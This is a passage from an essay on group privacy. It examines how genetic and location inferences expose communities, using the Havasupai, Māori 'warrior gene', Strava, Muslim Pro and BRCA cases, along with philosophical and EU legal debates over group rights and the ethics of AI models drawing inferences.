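The harm extended beyond the donors. If 180 members gave blood, about 470 did not, but statements about the tribe's ancestry and inbreeding describe them too. Removing the donors' names would not have protected these other members. *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* explains that American rules largely exempt research on samples that nobody can link to a person, yet such research can still stigmatise a group if the samples keep the group's name. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Havasupai, HeLa, and the Fallacy of Neutral Science* notes that using DNA to decide who belongs to a tribe can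 also undermine the tribe's sovereignty.

### Stigma from a weak genetic claim

Researchers had done a real body of work on Havasupai origins. In New Zealand, a far weaker inference gave more than half a million people a reputation for violence.

In 2006 the geneticist Rod Lea told a conference in Brisbane that Māori men were twice as likely as Europeans to carry one version of the MAOA gene. The gene codes for an enzyme that breaks down chemical messengers in the brain. Some earlier studies had linked it to aggression, and a journalist had nicknamed it the "warrior gene". Lea's research was meant to help explain smoking, but Progress Educational Trust, a British charity that covers genetics, reported him as saying that it also went a long way towards explaining some of the problems Māori have. Newspapers then blamed the gene for Māori violence.

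That conclusion required two separate facts. The variant had to be more common among Māori, and it had to make Māori men more aggressive. The critics Tony Merriman and Vicky Cameron objected that the findings came from only 17 men, who were not representative of Māori in general. If half of a random sample of 17 carry a variant, the standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 17) ≈ 0.12,

so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 74%. And nobody had tested whether the variant was associated with aggression among Māori at all. Hook (2009), in *"Warrior genes" and the disease of being Māori*, describes why the association could not simply be borrowed from other populations. In one study, high levels of the enzyme seemed to protect white people who had suffered abuse as children from later antisocial behaviour, but the same protection did not appear among non-white participants.

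Lea and a colleague, Geoffrey Chambers, later agreed that the link to present-day violence had no scientific support, and blamed much of the controversy on misquotation. They still suggested that long voyages and tribal warfare might have made the variant more common among Polynesians. A recent review, *Cultural, ethical, legal, and social considerations in genomics research with Indigenous Peoples*, concludes that no empirical data have confirmed the hypothesis that the gene explains Māori rates of aggression and crime.

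The claim could do damage even without that support because it offered a simple explanation for why Māori are convicted of violent crimes at a higher rate than other New Zealanders. Attributing this to a gene draws attention away from poverty, colonisation and the way courts treat Māori defendants. *Scientific responsibility for the dissemination and interpretation of genetic research* argues that scientists who use genetics to explain a social problem take on a duty to present the environmental and economic influences too. The same standard seems reasonable for an assistant asked about crime and ethnicity, since the old headlines are much easier to repeat than the rebuttal.

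It is unclear how much harm the claim did. It caused widespread offence, and Hook feared that insurers would charge Māori more or refuse to cover them, but gave no example of an insurer doing so. *Ethical challenges in global health-related stigma research* (Millum, Campbell and colleagues, 2019) includes the fear of discrimination and the beliefs people absorb about themselves among the effects of stigma. By that definition, stigma can harm people before any insurer acts, but it is also harder to measure.

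Discrimination is easier to prove when an institution turns an inference into a rule. The US Air Force Academy excluded people with sickle cell trait until 1981, when it dropped the policy after a lawsuit. People with the trait have one copy of the sickle cell gene and are usually healthy. Most Americans with the trait are Black, so the rule mainly excluded Black applicants, although it never mentioned race. The academy used individual tests, but it excluded everyone who tested positive because of a generalisation about the trait's risks.

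### Runners who mapped military bases

Location data can expose a group without revealing anything about its character. In late 2017 the exercise-tracking company Strava published a world map of its users' routes. Nathan Ruser, the student who discovered the problem, wrote in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Militaries Race to Cover their Tracks in Light of Strava Scandal* that the company had over 27 million users and the map contained more than three trillion data points. The map named nobody. MaltaToday's *Fitness app highlights sensitive military positions around the world* (2018) noted that it also left out activities users had marked as private and areas they had chosen to hide. So users had at least had a chance to opt out.

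In January 2018 Ruser pointed out that the map showed the outlines of military bases. Journalists soon found activity at bases they already knew about in Iraq and Somalia, and at others that were not widely known. The tracks of a few foreign soldiers stand out where hardly anyone else uses the app, whereas millions of jogs in New York's Central Park blur together. Bellingcat's *How to Use and Interpret Data from Strava's Activity Map* (2018) explained that even one person's patrol could be visible in such sparsely tracked places. The case combines the dependency that Barocas and Levy attribute to difference with one based on ties. The soldiers' habits differed from those of the people around them, and because the soldiers lived together, those who had never installed the app were as exposed as those who used it every morning.

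Satellite images already showed most of the sites, as Bellingcat noted, but the map added evidence of where people moved. The Guardian, quoted in FlowingData's *Secret army bases seen in public fitness tracking map*, found that it also revealed the internal layout of a large base that did not appear on commercial satellite maps. Fortune (2018) warned that attackers could use the map to find soldiers and their supply routes. US Central Command looked into the matter, and several armed forces considered banning fitness trackers. These reports are evidence that the map exposed sensitive information, but none of them linked an actual attack to it.

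The problem has continued since the original map. In January 2025 the French newspaper Le Monde reported that crew members of France's nuclear-armed submarines had been posting runs from their base in Brittany, and that gaps in their activity gave clues to when the submarines were on patrol. Yet an army can deal with this more easily than most groups, because it can order everyone to leave their trackers at home, while the congregation in case B can only ask its members to do so.

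### Prayer apps and immigration enforcement

The app Muslim Pro uses people's location to tell them when to pray and which way to face. In November 2020, Joseph Cox reported in Motherboard, a technology news site, that the app was sending location data to X-Mode, a broker that sold data to contractors working for the US military. Users had shared their location to practise their religion, and most had no reason to expect that it might go to military contractors.

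Nearly everyone who uses such an app is Muslim, so a record of which app supplied the coordinates was enough to infer a person's probable religion. A buyer could then look for places where many of those phones gathered, which would also expose worshippers who had never installed the app.

Muslim Pro said it would stop sharing data with X-Mode. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission banned X-Mode and its successor from selling data about visits to sensitive places, including religious organisations. Cox's reporting showed that the data were for sale and that X-Mode's customers included military contractors. It did not show that anyone had used Muslim Pro's data to detain or attack a particular person, although such use would probably be secret.

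In September 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement had bought access to a tool, updated daily, that draws on location data from hundreds of millions of phones. With such a tool, an officer looking for the congregation in case B might not need the user's weekly plan, so an assistant that withheld the address would close off only one of several ways to find it. The assistant's discretion still has some value, because raw location data have to be searched and interpreted, whereas the plan states the place and time in words. A neighbour who cannot buy commercial surveillance tools could read the plan.

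### The harm of not inferring

A group can also be harmed when nobody draws an accurate inference about it. Testing 10,000 Ashkenazi Jews for the BRCA founder variants in case A should find about 250 carriers, whereas testing 10,000 people from the general population for any harmful BRCA variant would find between 12 and 33.

Doctors have traditionally offered the test to people with a strong family history of cancer. In a British trial published in 2015, Ranjit Manchanda and colleagues compared that approach with testing everyone. They randomly assigned 1,034 Ashkenazi Jews to be offered the test either regardless of family history or only if their family history met clinical criteria. After the main comparison, they offered it to people in the second group who had not qualified. They found 27 carriers in all, 56% of whom did not meet the criteria. Family history misses carriers partly because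 a woman can inherit a variant through several generations of men, who are much less likely to develop breast cancer and cannot develop ovarian cancer.

With only 27 carriers, the true proportion missed could be between about 37% and 74%. Even at 37%, screening by family history alone would miss more than 90 of the 250 carriers expected among 10,000 people. The trial also found no significant difference in anxiety, depression or quality of life between the two groups after three months. This weakens the case for keeping quiet about ancestry to spare people distress, although the participants were volunteers and may have been less easily worried than others. The trial did not measure how many cancers or deaths the tests prevented.

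An assistant that ignored ancestry to avoid stereotyping would have the same flaw as the family-history criteria. If the user in case A had no affected relatives and had not taken a DNA test, the assistant might treat them as a member of the general population and give them no reason to get tested.

Ashkenazi Jews can benefit from this inference because researchers have studied them extensively. Indigenous people make up less than 0.05% of participants in genetic research worldwide, according to *Perspectives on Genetic Research*, a survey of Navajo community members. The Navajo Nation adopted a moratorium on such research in 2002. The lack of data also affects patients who want nothing to do with research. When a laboratory finds an unfamiliar variant in a sick child, it checks how common the variant is in databases of other people's DNA. A variant common among healthy people is unlikely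 to cause a rare disease. But if the child's community is missing from the databases, a harmless variant that many of its members carry can look rare and suspicious, and doctors may stop looking for the real cause.

*Indigenous Genomic Databases* warns of a widening "genomic divide", in which the people with the worst health gain least from genetics. It also gives a counterexample from British Columbia, where researchers worked with the Gitxsan First Nation to investigate an unusually high rate of sudden cardiac death and traced many cases to an inherited heart rhythm disorder. Like the 7% figure for schizophrenia, this was a claim that a small Indigenous community had a high rate of a serious disease. But the Gitxsan had cooperated in the research, the claim was well supported, and doctors could use it to find and treat relatives at risk.

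Rules meant to protect a group can also keep it out of research. Millum and colleagues describe South African trials of drugs that prevent HIV infection, in which anyone under 18 needed a parent's or guardian's consent to take part. Many of the girls at greatest risk had lost their parents, often to AIDS, and had no formal guardian. The requirement therefore tended to exclude the girls who most needed evidence that the drugs would work for people their age.

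Markow's lawyer made a similar argument about the Havasupai, telling ICT it was "a bitter irony" that an underserved people might become even more underserved. The loss is real, but the tribe had asked for help with diabetes, and it closed the village to researchers only after learning what else they had done with its members' blood.

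## Can a group have a right to privacy?

The Havasupai who never gave blood and the soldiers who never installed Strava would have had little basis for a complaint under data protection law, because nobody had misused data about them as individuals. European law protects information about an "identified or identifiable" person. Floridi (2014), in *Open Data, Data Protection, and Group Privacy*, pointed out that both the EU's 1995 directive and the draft of its replacement exempted data that no longer identify anyone. Yet people who analyse large datasets often want to learn about a group, such as those who attend a certain mosque or carry a certain gene, rather than any particular person, and removing names leaves that information intact.

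### The sardine and the shoal

Floridi compares most people to sardines. A sardine may think the net is meant for it, but the net is meant for the whole shoal, so saving the sardine requires protecting the shoal. He calls it a "very dangerous fallacy" to assume that a group is safe once the data no longer identify its members.

The comparison supports the modest claim that protecting a group is sometimes the only way to protect its members. Floridi also makes the bolder claim that a group can have a right to privacy that its members do not have separately, just as a nation has a right to self-determination that no citizen holds alone.

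In a chapter of *Group Privacy* (Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot, 2017), Floridi argues that a group can hold rights that its members don't hold individually. He compares a group to a pile of library books. People who deny that groups have rights think a right is like authorship, since each book has an author but the pile has none. Moderates think it is like flammability, which the pile has because each book does. Floridi thinks some rights are like being too heavy for one person to carry, which can be true of the pile but not of any single book.

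One objection is that almost any set of people could count as a group. A congregation of 50 contains about 1.1 quadrillion possible sets, and it would be absurd to give each of them rights. Floridi replies that nobody has to list the groups in advance. In his view, people produce groups by describing a society at a particular level and for a particular purpose, rather than discovering them or simply inventing them. For example, the buyers of a faulty tumble dryer become a group when lawyers need to decide who can join a lawsuit. A retailer that sets out to reach every pregnant woman in Oxford has picked out the group whose privacy it may violate, so it cannot reasonably claim that no such group exists.

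This shows that a group can exist, but not that it can hold a right. Floridi argues that it can, because privacy protects information that partly makes people and groups who they are. He therefore compares a breach of privacy to kidnapping rather than trespass. His example of a right that belongs to the group itself is the right to a private funeral. It would be odd to say that each mourner holds this right separately, or that the privacy they want is the sum of each mourner's privacy.

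The example is convincing, but the mourners know one another and have chosen to keep others out. Floridi's list of groups at risk also includes dog owners, people who share a postcode and carriers of a particular gene. Describing society at a certain level of abstraction is enough to pick these people out, but it doesn't give them a shared identity that an outsider could damage.

### Groups that nobody joined

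Linnet Taylor's chapter in the collection is about people who may not know they belong to a group. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, researchers used mobile phone data to find out where people leaving the capital had gone, so that cholera prevention could reach them. These people were a group only in that they had left the same place. Taylor warns that a government could use the same technique on migrants crossing the Mediterranean. It would learn from their phones where they had come from and by what route, and might decide on that basis whether to rescue them, without needing anyone's name.

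Taylor presents the migrant case only as a possibility, but it shows why safeguards designed for individuals may not help. An analyst who works with anonymous records has no duty to tell anyone, and people can't object to the result if they don't know that an algorithm has grouped them.

Alessandro Mantelero, a lawyer who also contributed to Taylor and colleagues' collection, proposes a right of "collective privacy", which would limit the harm that invasive or discriminatory data processing can do to a group. One of his examples is a lender that scores people by the small area in which they live, regardless of their own finances. Mantelero argues that the residents have a collective interest in not being marked as likely defaulters, even though some of them may not mind the lender using their data. He bases this interest on values that their society treats as fundamental, such as equality,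 rather than on the sum of the residents' opinions.

Under Mantelero's proposal, the wrong lies in how others use information about a group rather than in their having it. A lender can know an area's default rate without wronging anyone, but the problem arises when it uses that rate to turn away a resident who has always paid. But if the interest in preventing this rests on society's fundamental values, it is less clear that the interest belongs to the group, because people in the next postcode also have an interest in living without discrimination. He would have data protection authorities assess such risks in advance, since groups like these cannot choose representatives.

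### Shared secrets and inferences

Philosophers who are sceptical of rights for algorithmic groups reply that "group privacy" can mean either the privacy of a secret that a group keeps or inferential privacy, which people can lose without having shared a secret or even having met.

A group that keeps a secret rarely needs to keep it from everyone. When an American football team agrees on its next play in a huddle, television viewers can overhear as long as the opposing team doesn't. In general, a group G keeps a set of facts private from a rival group R if everyone in G knows the facts and nobody in R does. This privacy belongs to the group as a whole, like the weight of the pile of books. The facts are not private to any one member, since all the members know them.

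The sceptics accept that an organised group may have a right to this kind of privacy. People cannot worship, grieve or make plans together without sharing things they would not tell a stranger. A football club also has its own interest in hiding a player's personal troubles from its opponents, and it would still have such interests if every current player left.

### Why an absolute right against inference fails

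If smokers had had an absolute right to stop others from drawing sensitive conclusions about them, they could have vetoed the research that showed smoking causes cancer. Smokers who were unable to quit might have had a reason to do so, because they stood to gain little from the finding and might have had to pay more for insurance. People who had not yet started smoking had the most to gain, but they would have had no say in the decision.

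People also draw many inferences without trying. Someone who sees a friend at home every weekday may realise that the friend has lost their job. Nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so the friend cannot have a right that others never notice such things. (Whether a deliberate inference can wrong the person it concerns is a separate question.)

These arguments rule out only an absolute right. The sceptics accept, at least for the sake of argument, that there may be a limited right to as much inferential privacy as possible without unreasonably burdening others, but they warn that its boundaries will often be unclear.

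Even so, the idea of unreasonable cost helps with case A. If Ashkenazi Jews could forbid research on the BRCA founder variants, some carriers would die of cancers that doctors could have caught or prevented. If they could only stop insurers from using a Jewish surname to predict risk, the predictions would be a little less accurate, and other customers might pay slightly more. A limited right would restrict the insurer much more than the geneticist, which is close to Mantelero's position.

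### Could a statistical group hold a limited right?

There are two main theories of what rights are for. According to the interest theory, a right protects one of its holder's interests. According to the will theory, a right gives its holder control over someone else's duty, as when a creditor can demand repayment or forgive the debt.

The sceptics argue that a statistical group cannot hold a right to inferential privacy on either theory. Carriers of a founder variant may each want to avoid higher premiums, but the group has no interest beyond the sum of theirs. The group also cannot control anyone's duty, because carriers who are unaware of one another cannot decide together whether to enforce or waive it. They could if they formed an association, but they would then be an organised group.

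The sceptics apply this view even to a society that punishes homosexuality so severely that gay people cannot recognise themselves as a community. An algorithm that identified them could endanger them all. The sceptics accept that each person would have a strong interest in not being singled out, but hold that any right would belong to them as individuals.

One objection to the argument from the will theory is that it would also deny rights to infants, who cannot enforce or waive duties. Many philosophers reject the theory for this reason. In Taylor and colleagues' collection, Dara Hallinan and Paul de Hert discuss people who share a genetic trait without knowing it, and suggest that the law could treat them only as it treats people who lack legal capacity, so someone else would have to act for them. But an infant has interests of its own, and the sceptics deny that a statistical group does.

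The answer to that depends on which version of the interest theory is right. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that a collective right does not require a group to have interests beyond those of its members. It is enough that

- the members have an interest, as members, in some public good;
- their interests together are important enough to place a duty on someone else; and
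- no one member's interest would be enough alone.

Carriers might meet these conditions. An insurance market that ignores founder variants benefits all carriers or none. One person's wish for a lower premium would hardly justify regulating an industry, but the wishes of many thousands might.

A group right to privacy differs in practice from a large number of individual claims because it changes who can waive the right. If each applicant can waive it separately, people who have tested negative will show insurers their results in return for a discount, and insurers will start to suspect anyone who does not. Barocas and Levy attribute this dependency to difference, and individual rights make it worse. A rule that nobody can waive alone would prevent it.

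Floridi and the sceptics disagree about groups whose members never find out that they have been profiled. When people do find out, Floridi says, they have the chance to act as a group. They can then organise, and the sceptics agree that organised groups can have rights. In their introduction, Taylor and colleagues maintain that a group has a right to have its privacy restored even if no member knows about the profiling. The sceptics would say that, at most, each member has such a right.

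Group rights can also be used against a group's own members. Ugo Pagallo, another contributor to the collection, warns that if a group held rights over data as a corporation does, it could decide whether others may collect, share or delete its members' data, regardless of what those members wanted. In case A, a body claiming to speak for Ashkenazi Jews might be able to stop the user from uploading their own DNA. Pagallo prefers collective rights meant to protect the members as individuals.

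### The congregation and the carriers

The congregation in case B can hold a right on either theory. Its members have a common interest in meeting unobserved, and they can decide together whom to tell. Their timetable is also a shared secret, like the football team's. The landlord and a few neighbours may know it, but immigration officers do not.

However, the assistant inferred the timetable, so case B involves both a shared secret and inferential privacy. The sceptics deliberately take no position on whether organised groups have a right to inferential privacy. Presumably they sometimes do, because a right to keep a secret gives little protection if outsiders are free to reconstruct the secret from phone records. The right would have to be limited, since a passer-by who sees 50 people arrive every Friday evening cannot help drawing a conclusion. But it could cover a company that searches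 location data for places of worship, because the company can easily stop.

Case A involves two overlapping groups. Hallinan and De Hert distinguish "genetic classes", which match a recognised social group, from "genetic categories", which exist only in people's DNA. Ashkenazi Jews are a genetic class, and carriers of a founder variant are a genetic category that includes people with no known Jewish ancestry. An insurer that relies on surnames uses being Ashkenazi as weak evidence of carrying the variant.

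The community whose name serves as the proxy therefore has a complaint, whether or not the carriers have one as a group. But the complaint is easy to state on behalf of a single applicant, who has to pay for a risk he or she probably doesn't have, so an individual right may be enough to deal with it.

### A right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed such a right in 2019. They were concerned that European law gives people more control over the data they hand over than over the conclusions companies draw from that data. In a 2014 case, for instance, applicants for Dutch residence permits asked to see the legal analysis behind the decisions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that they could see the personal data in the analysis, but that the analysis itself was not personal data.

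The proposed right covers "high-risk" inferences. These are inferences that invade privacy or damage someone's reputation, or that are hard to verify but still influence important decisions. Before relying on one, an organisation would have to explain

- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision in question; and
- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

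The person concerned could then challenge an unreasonable inference afterwards.

An insurer that used a Jewish surname to estimate cancer risk would struggle with all three. A surname is a crude proxy for ethnicity, an applicant's ethnicity is a dubious basis for a price, and the prediction is wrong for nearly everyone it affects. The insurer would have to justify the inference beforehand, so the applicant would not need to belong to an organised group or even suspect that the insurer had drawn it.

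Existing laws against genetic discrimination do not always cover this kind of inference. The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act bars employers from using genetic information, but its regulations do not count race or ethnicity as genetic information unless it came from a genetic test. An employee penalized because of their surname would have to rely on ordinary discrimination law.

The proposal is less useful to the congregation. Six months of coordinates very reliably show where and when it meets, so requiring inferences to be accurate doesn't protect it. Its members would have to argue that the inference was unacceptable for the purpose, and it might not count as an inference about any of them individually. An individual right thus suits the statistical group in case A better than the organised group in case B, while roughly the reverse is true of a group right.

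### What European law provides

Taylor and colleagues concluded in 2017 that group privacy had "little to no legal traction". They noted that since 2002 the European Court of Human Rights had let organisations invoke the right to privacy in only about ten cases, compared with thousands brought by individuals. The court made an exception in 2024. It ruled for an association of older Swiss women in a case about climate policy, under the article that protects private life, but rejected the complaints of four women who had also applied individually. The court based this exception on the special nature of climate change, so the ruling may not help groups that complain about data.

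The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the 1995 directive in 2018, still protects only identifiable people and exempts anonymous data. It therefore does not cover a published statistic such as "1 in 40 Ashkenazi Jews carries a founder variant". But if an insurer attaches that figure to a named applicant, the result is information about an identifiable person.

The regulation also gives extra protection to sensitive data, including data about health and data that reveal someone's ethnic origin or religious beliefs. An organisation may not process such data without explicit consent or another specific justification. The Court of Justice has extended this protection to many inferences. In 2022 it ruled that publishing the name of an official's partner could amount to processing sensitive data, because the name could indirectly reveal the official's sexual orientation.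 In a 2023 case about Meta, it held that records of the websites and apps people use can also be sensitive, even if what they reveal is incorrect or concerns someone who doesn't use the social network. In 2024 it treated orders for non-prescription medicines from an online pharmacy as health data, even though the customer might have been buying for someone else.

Under these rulings, the law protects absent people as long as someone can identify them. If the user in case A uploads a family history that names a sister with breast cancer, the sister's diagnosis is also sensitive data. The GDPR does not apply to what the user does for purely personal purposes, but it applies to a company that decides how the assistant processes the file.

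The EU's AI Act goes further and bans some inferences outright. Since February 2025 it has prohibited systems that use biometric data, such as images of faces, to categorise people individually by inferred race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. There are exceptions for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets and for some police work. Consent does not lift the ban, so it resembles a rule that no member of a group can waive alone. But the ban is narrow and does not cover inferences from surnames or phone coordinates, which are not biometric data, or inferences about the risk of an illness. Because it applies only to systems that categorise people individually, it also seems not to cover one that estimates the ethnic make-up of a crowd without assigning anyone to a category.

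In case B, the user's Friday visits probably count as sensitive data because they reveal the user's religion, and the user can give explicit consent to their use. If the assistant names another member in the weekly plan, that person has rights under the GDPR too. But if the plan states only that a congregation meets at a certain address at seven on Fridays, it identifies none of the other members. They would probably have no rights over that sentence, even though an immigration officer would need nothing more to find them.

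## Does a consenting user wrong the others?

Even if the other members of the congregation have no legal rights over the weekly plan, someone may still have wronged them by producing it. The user shared the coordinates, and the assistant inferred from them where and when the congregation meets. In case A, the user shares a DNA file, and the assistant can infer from it that the user's sister may carry the same variant. Sharing and inferring need to be judged separately. This section starts with inference because, if an inference can never violate anyone's privacy, it is hard to see how the user could do so merely by making one possible.

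### Can an inference violate someone's privacy?

In a 1975 article, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson held that people can waive a right to privacy without meaning to, for example by leaving a private photograph where visitors can hardly avoid seeing it. Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, point out that her reasoning also seems to cover anything a visitor can work out from the photograph. They reject it because they hold that people can only waive a right intentionally, and so give up their privacy only over what they intend to disclose.

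Rumbold and Wilson's main example is Annabel, an actress who posts her DNA online under her own name to promote medical research. She has a rare disorder that she keeps secret, and she does not realise that a specialist could detect it from her DNA. Brian, a researcher, does so and tells the newspapers. On Thomson's view, he violates no right of Annabel's. Rumbold and Wilson disagree, because Annabel meant to publish her DNA but not her diagnosis.

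Rumbold and Wilson apply the same test to Radar, an app that the charity Samaritans launched in 2014. Radar scanned the public posts of people whom a user followed on Twitter and alerted the user to signs of suicidal thoughts. The charity did not tell the people whose posts it scanned, and argued that privacy was not an issue because the posts were public. It withdrew the app after protests, nine days after the launch. Rumbold and Wilson hold that scanning posts for these signs violates privacy because most people treat suicidal thoughts as private. They would allow a similar analysis to detect seasonal flu, which carries no stigma.

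This view is demanding for people who are good at drawing conclusions. If Sherlock Holmes met Annabel at a party and tried to deduce her disorder from her anecdotes, he would infringe her right even if he told nobody. Rumbold and Wilson accept this but limit the duty to avoid such inferences. It excludes conclusions people cannot help drawing, and it covers only what they have reason to think the other person wants to keep private. Other considerations can also outweigh the duty, as when a detective investigates a suspect.

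Hanin (2022), in *Privacy Rights Forfeiture*, agrees that people can have rights against inferences but objects that Rumbold and Wilson's account protects careless people too much and blameless people too little. If a couple argue loudly with the windows open, Rumbold and Wilson would have the neighbours try not to listen too closely. Hanin thinks the couple have forfeited their right, because they should have known the risk, took no reasonable precautions, and would be imposing an unfair burden on the neighbours.

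The objection about blameless people matters more here. People who do not know what someone wants to keep private will usually guess from the majority's norms, so minorities' privacy will be less well protected. Rumbold and Wilson imagine an English villager who shares a photograph of a married Orthodox Jewish woman with her hair uncovered, unaware that she would mind. They reply that people should consider whether someone belongs to a minority and what its norms are. But on their view, a villager who takes every care and still gets it wrong would violate no right. Hanin would say the villager has blamelessly violated the woman's right and owes her something modest, such as an apology and an explanation.

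The absent people in cases A and B have disclosed nothing, so they have not waived or forfeited any right they may have against inferences. If such rights exist, the sister and the congregation have a stronger claim than Annabel, who posted her own DNA.

Munch (2021), in *Don't Look*, defends such rights by comparing a statistical inference to using an X-ray device to look inside someone's private safe. The X-ray can show what is in the safe, whereas a statistical inference yields only a probability (most Fs are Gs, this person is an F, so this person is probably a G). Munch argues that this difference need not matter morally, because the main objections to the X-ray also apply to a confident prediction. For example, if the worry is that others will misuse what they learn, an immigration officer who is 95% sure where the congregation meets is about as dangerous as one who has watched people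 go in.

The comparison with the safe depends on how confident the prediction is. Six months of coordinates make the congregation's meeting place almost certain. A founder variant in the user's DNA means a full sibling has about a 50% chance of carrying it, but a Jewish surname is only weak evidence about an applicant. The safe is therefore a poor model for the applicant, whose complaint is that the insurer acted on a bad guess, not that it discovered a secret.

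Even when the prediction is good, similar consequences do not make two acts equally wrong. A chef who steals a rival's recipe and one who reconstructs it by tasting the dish end up with the same knowledge, but only the thief has violated the rival's rights. Mainz (2022) draws a similar distinction in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, arguing that someone who X-rays the safe obtains information illegitimately, while someone who infers its contents may have been entitled to all the information they used.

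Mainz generalises this into the Inference Principle: people can infer anything from information they obtained legitimately without violating anyone's right to privacy. Suppose Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis, without knowing that this means his kidneys have failed. Tom knows what it means from a textbook. Since Tom obtained both facts legitimately and only put them together, Mainz cannot see where he could have violated Smith's privacy. The reasoning resembles Robert Nozick's theory of justice, on which a distribution of goods is just if it arose by just steps from a just starting point.

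Mainz also argues that Rumbold and Wilson's view leads to strange duties. A data scientist might know that owners of a certain pickup truck usually vote Republican, and be unable to avoid inferring the politics of a truck-owning neighbour who wants to keep them private. On their view, the data scientist would have a duty to avoid finding out what the neighbour drives, even if the neighbour loved talking about his truck.

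In these examples, the person concerned chose to reveal something. But Facebook might use what people post to infer the politics of a friend who has never had an account. Mainz replies that people constantly draw such conclusions about their friends' friends, and that a theory that treated all of them as violations would be very hard to accept. Facebook may still use the inference wrongly. It may also have learned illegitimately who the person's friends are, by getting users to upload their contacts, in which case the Inference Principle does not excuse the inference.

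As that concession shows, the principle depends heavily on the word "legitimately". We can use the principle to judge whether an inference adds a new wrong to the collection of the data, but not whether the collection was acceptable. The dispute in case B is mainly about the collection, because the user's records reveal a meeting of 50 people and only one of them agreed to hand the records over.

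The principle is also hard to accept when many harmless facts add up to a dangerous one. Rumbold and Wilson describe Creepy, a program that extracted locations from the photos and tweets a person had published and plotted them on a map. No single photo revealed much, but together they showed where the person lived and worked. According to the Inference Principle, making the map violates nobody's privacy if viewing the photos didn't, and the wrong begins only when a stalker uses the map, though many people would say it begins when the map is made.

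Munch, in *Why the NSA didn’t diminish your privacy*, has since proposed that every violation of the right to privacy is a kind of inquiry, meaning an attempt to answer a question by taking steps. Buying an X-ray device to spy on someone is not yet a violation, but pointing it at their house is. An immigration officer who searches phone records for places of worship is inquiring into the congregation. An assistant that plans the user's week is inquiring into the user's free time, and works out the congregation's timetable only as a by-product. The assistant may still violate the congregation's privacy, because Munch allows for careless violations, such as playing with an X-ray machine and happening to see into a neighbour's house. But the user who only hands over the coordinates is not looking into anyone else's affairs, even carelessly.

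### Can sharing wrong someone?

In *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*, Munch and Mainz ask whether people can violate others' privacy just by sharing information about themselves. Their example is Peter, who takes a genetic test, learns that he is predisposed to a heart disease, and posts the news online. His identical twin, Carl, is furious. Carl took a similar test years ago and told nobody, because the result would also have revealed Peter's predisposition. Peter says he has a right to share facts about himself, while Carl says he has a right to decide who learns facts about him.

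Munch and Mainz deliberately do not take sides. They treat the twins as the most favourable case for the view that sharing can violate someone else's privacy, and argue that even if Carl is right, no general duty follows.

One of their arguments relies on a condition from the philosopher Renée Jorgensen Bolinger, that a right should impose a duty on people only if they can in principle know the facts on which the duty depends. Otherwise, people acting in good faith will commit wrongs they had no way of avoiding, or give up things they were free to do. Suppose Miles is worried about his brother and describes the brother's odd behaviour to a friend, carefully leaving out anything about health. The friend has read a lot of medical research and works out what is wrong. If enabling an inference violated the brother's rights, Miles would owe his brother redress for an inference he could not have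 foreseen. What a listener can infer depends on the listener's knowledge and reasoning ability, and speakers can rarely judge either.

One possible reply draws on Hanin's idea of blameless violations. If Miles could wrong his brother without being at fault, and owed him only an explanation, the unfairness would be much smaller. But almost anything people say about their lives might let someone infer something about somebody else, so even these small obligations would add up quickly.

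The other argument is about fairness. Munch and Mainz suppose that people had a wide duty not to share anything that exposes others, and ask what people would then give up when they share something about themselves. Someone who sends a friend a beach photo permits the friend to look at it. Does the sender also permit the friend to infer that the sender has early skin cancer, or that a quarrel is why the sender isn't wearing a wedding ring?

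If people are responsible for unforeseeable inferences about others but keep all their own protection against unforeseeable inferences about themselves, the rules are lopsided. If they give up that protection too, they lose control over conclusions they could not have anticipated, which is unfair for the same reason that blaming Miles would be. The table shows all four combinations.

| | Sharing a fact permits access to that fact only | Sharing a fact also permits inferences from it |
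|---|---|---|
| **No duty to avoid exposing others by inference** | Acceptable | Unfair to the people whose privacy is at stake |
| **Duty to avoid exposing others by inference** | Unfair to those who share | Unfair to both |

Munch and Mainz conclude that only the top-left combination is acceptable. When people share facts about themselves, they do not violate others' privacy or give up any rights they may have against inferences. This leaves open whether the friend who works out the illness wrongs Miles's brother.

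The argument about fairness seems the weaker of the two. Someone who exposes a relative risks another person's privacy, so there may be good reason to treat them differently from someone who posts a revealing photo of themselves. Everyone is also sometimes the sharer and sometimes the person exposed, so the burdens of a rule on sharers might even out over a lifetime. The argument about knowledge does not depend on how these burdens balance, and it is enough to rule out a general duty.

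Munch and Mainz accept that it may still be wrong to knowingly give data to a company that uses it to train invasive algorithms, even without knowing exactly what the company will infer. They regard this as contributing to someone else's wrongdoing, not as a violation of privacy. They also suggest that those who routinely exploit privacy dependencies may have duties of their own, and that people may owe it to one another to regulate the practice collectively. Regulation becomes more important if individuals usually have no duty to withhold their data.

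### Why DNA may be an exception

Genetic data may be different because people know that relatives share much of their DNA, and know that others know it too. The philosopher David Lewis calls this common knowledge. If it is also easy to find out who someone's relatives are, a person who publishes their DNA cannot claim that they had no way of knowing what others might infer. Munch and Mainz therefore think Carl may have a complaint that Miles's brother lacks.

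The user in case A almost certainly knows that a variant that runs in the family might also be found in a sister. But many people may know little more about genes than this. Rumbold and Wilson's Annabel did not realise that her DNA would reveal her own disorder. If that is believable, many people must know that DNA contains information about relatives without knowing what that information is.

The exception barely helps Ashkenazi Jews in general. Few users would know that their file could help refine an estimate about the whole community. The user therefore has reason to think about a few close relatives at most.

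Asking for private medical advice also differs from publishing a result, as Peter did. If the provider keeps the file confidential, only the user learns anything about the sister's risk, and the user is her sibling and needs the same information for their own health. The sister would have a much stronger complaint if the user posted the result or the provider passed it on.

### When the assistant draws the inference

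Munch and Mainz do not discuss AI assistants, but extending their argument to assistants suggests that some of the responsibility shifts from the user to the assistant.

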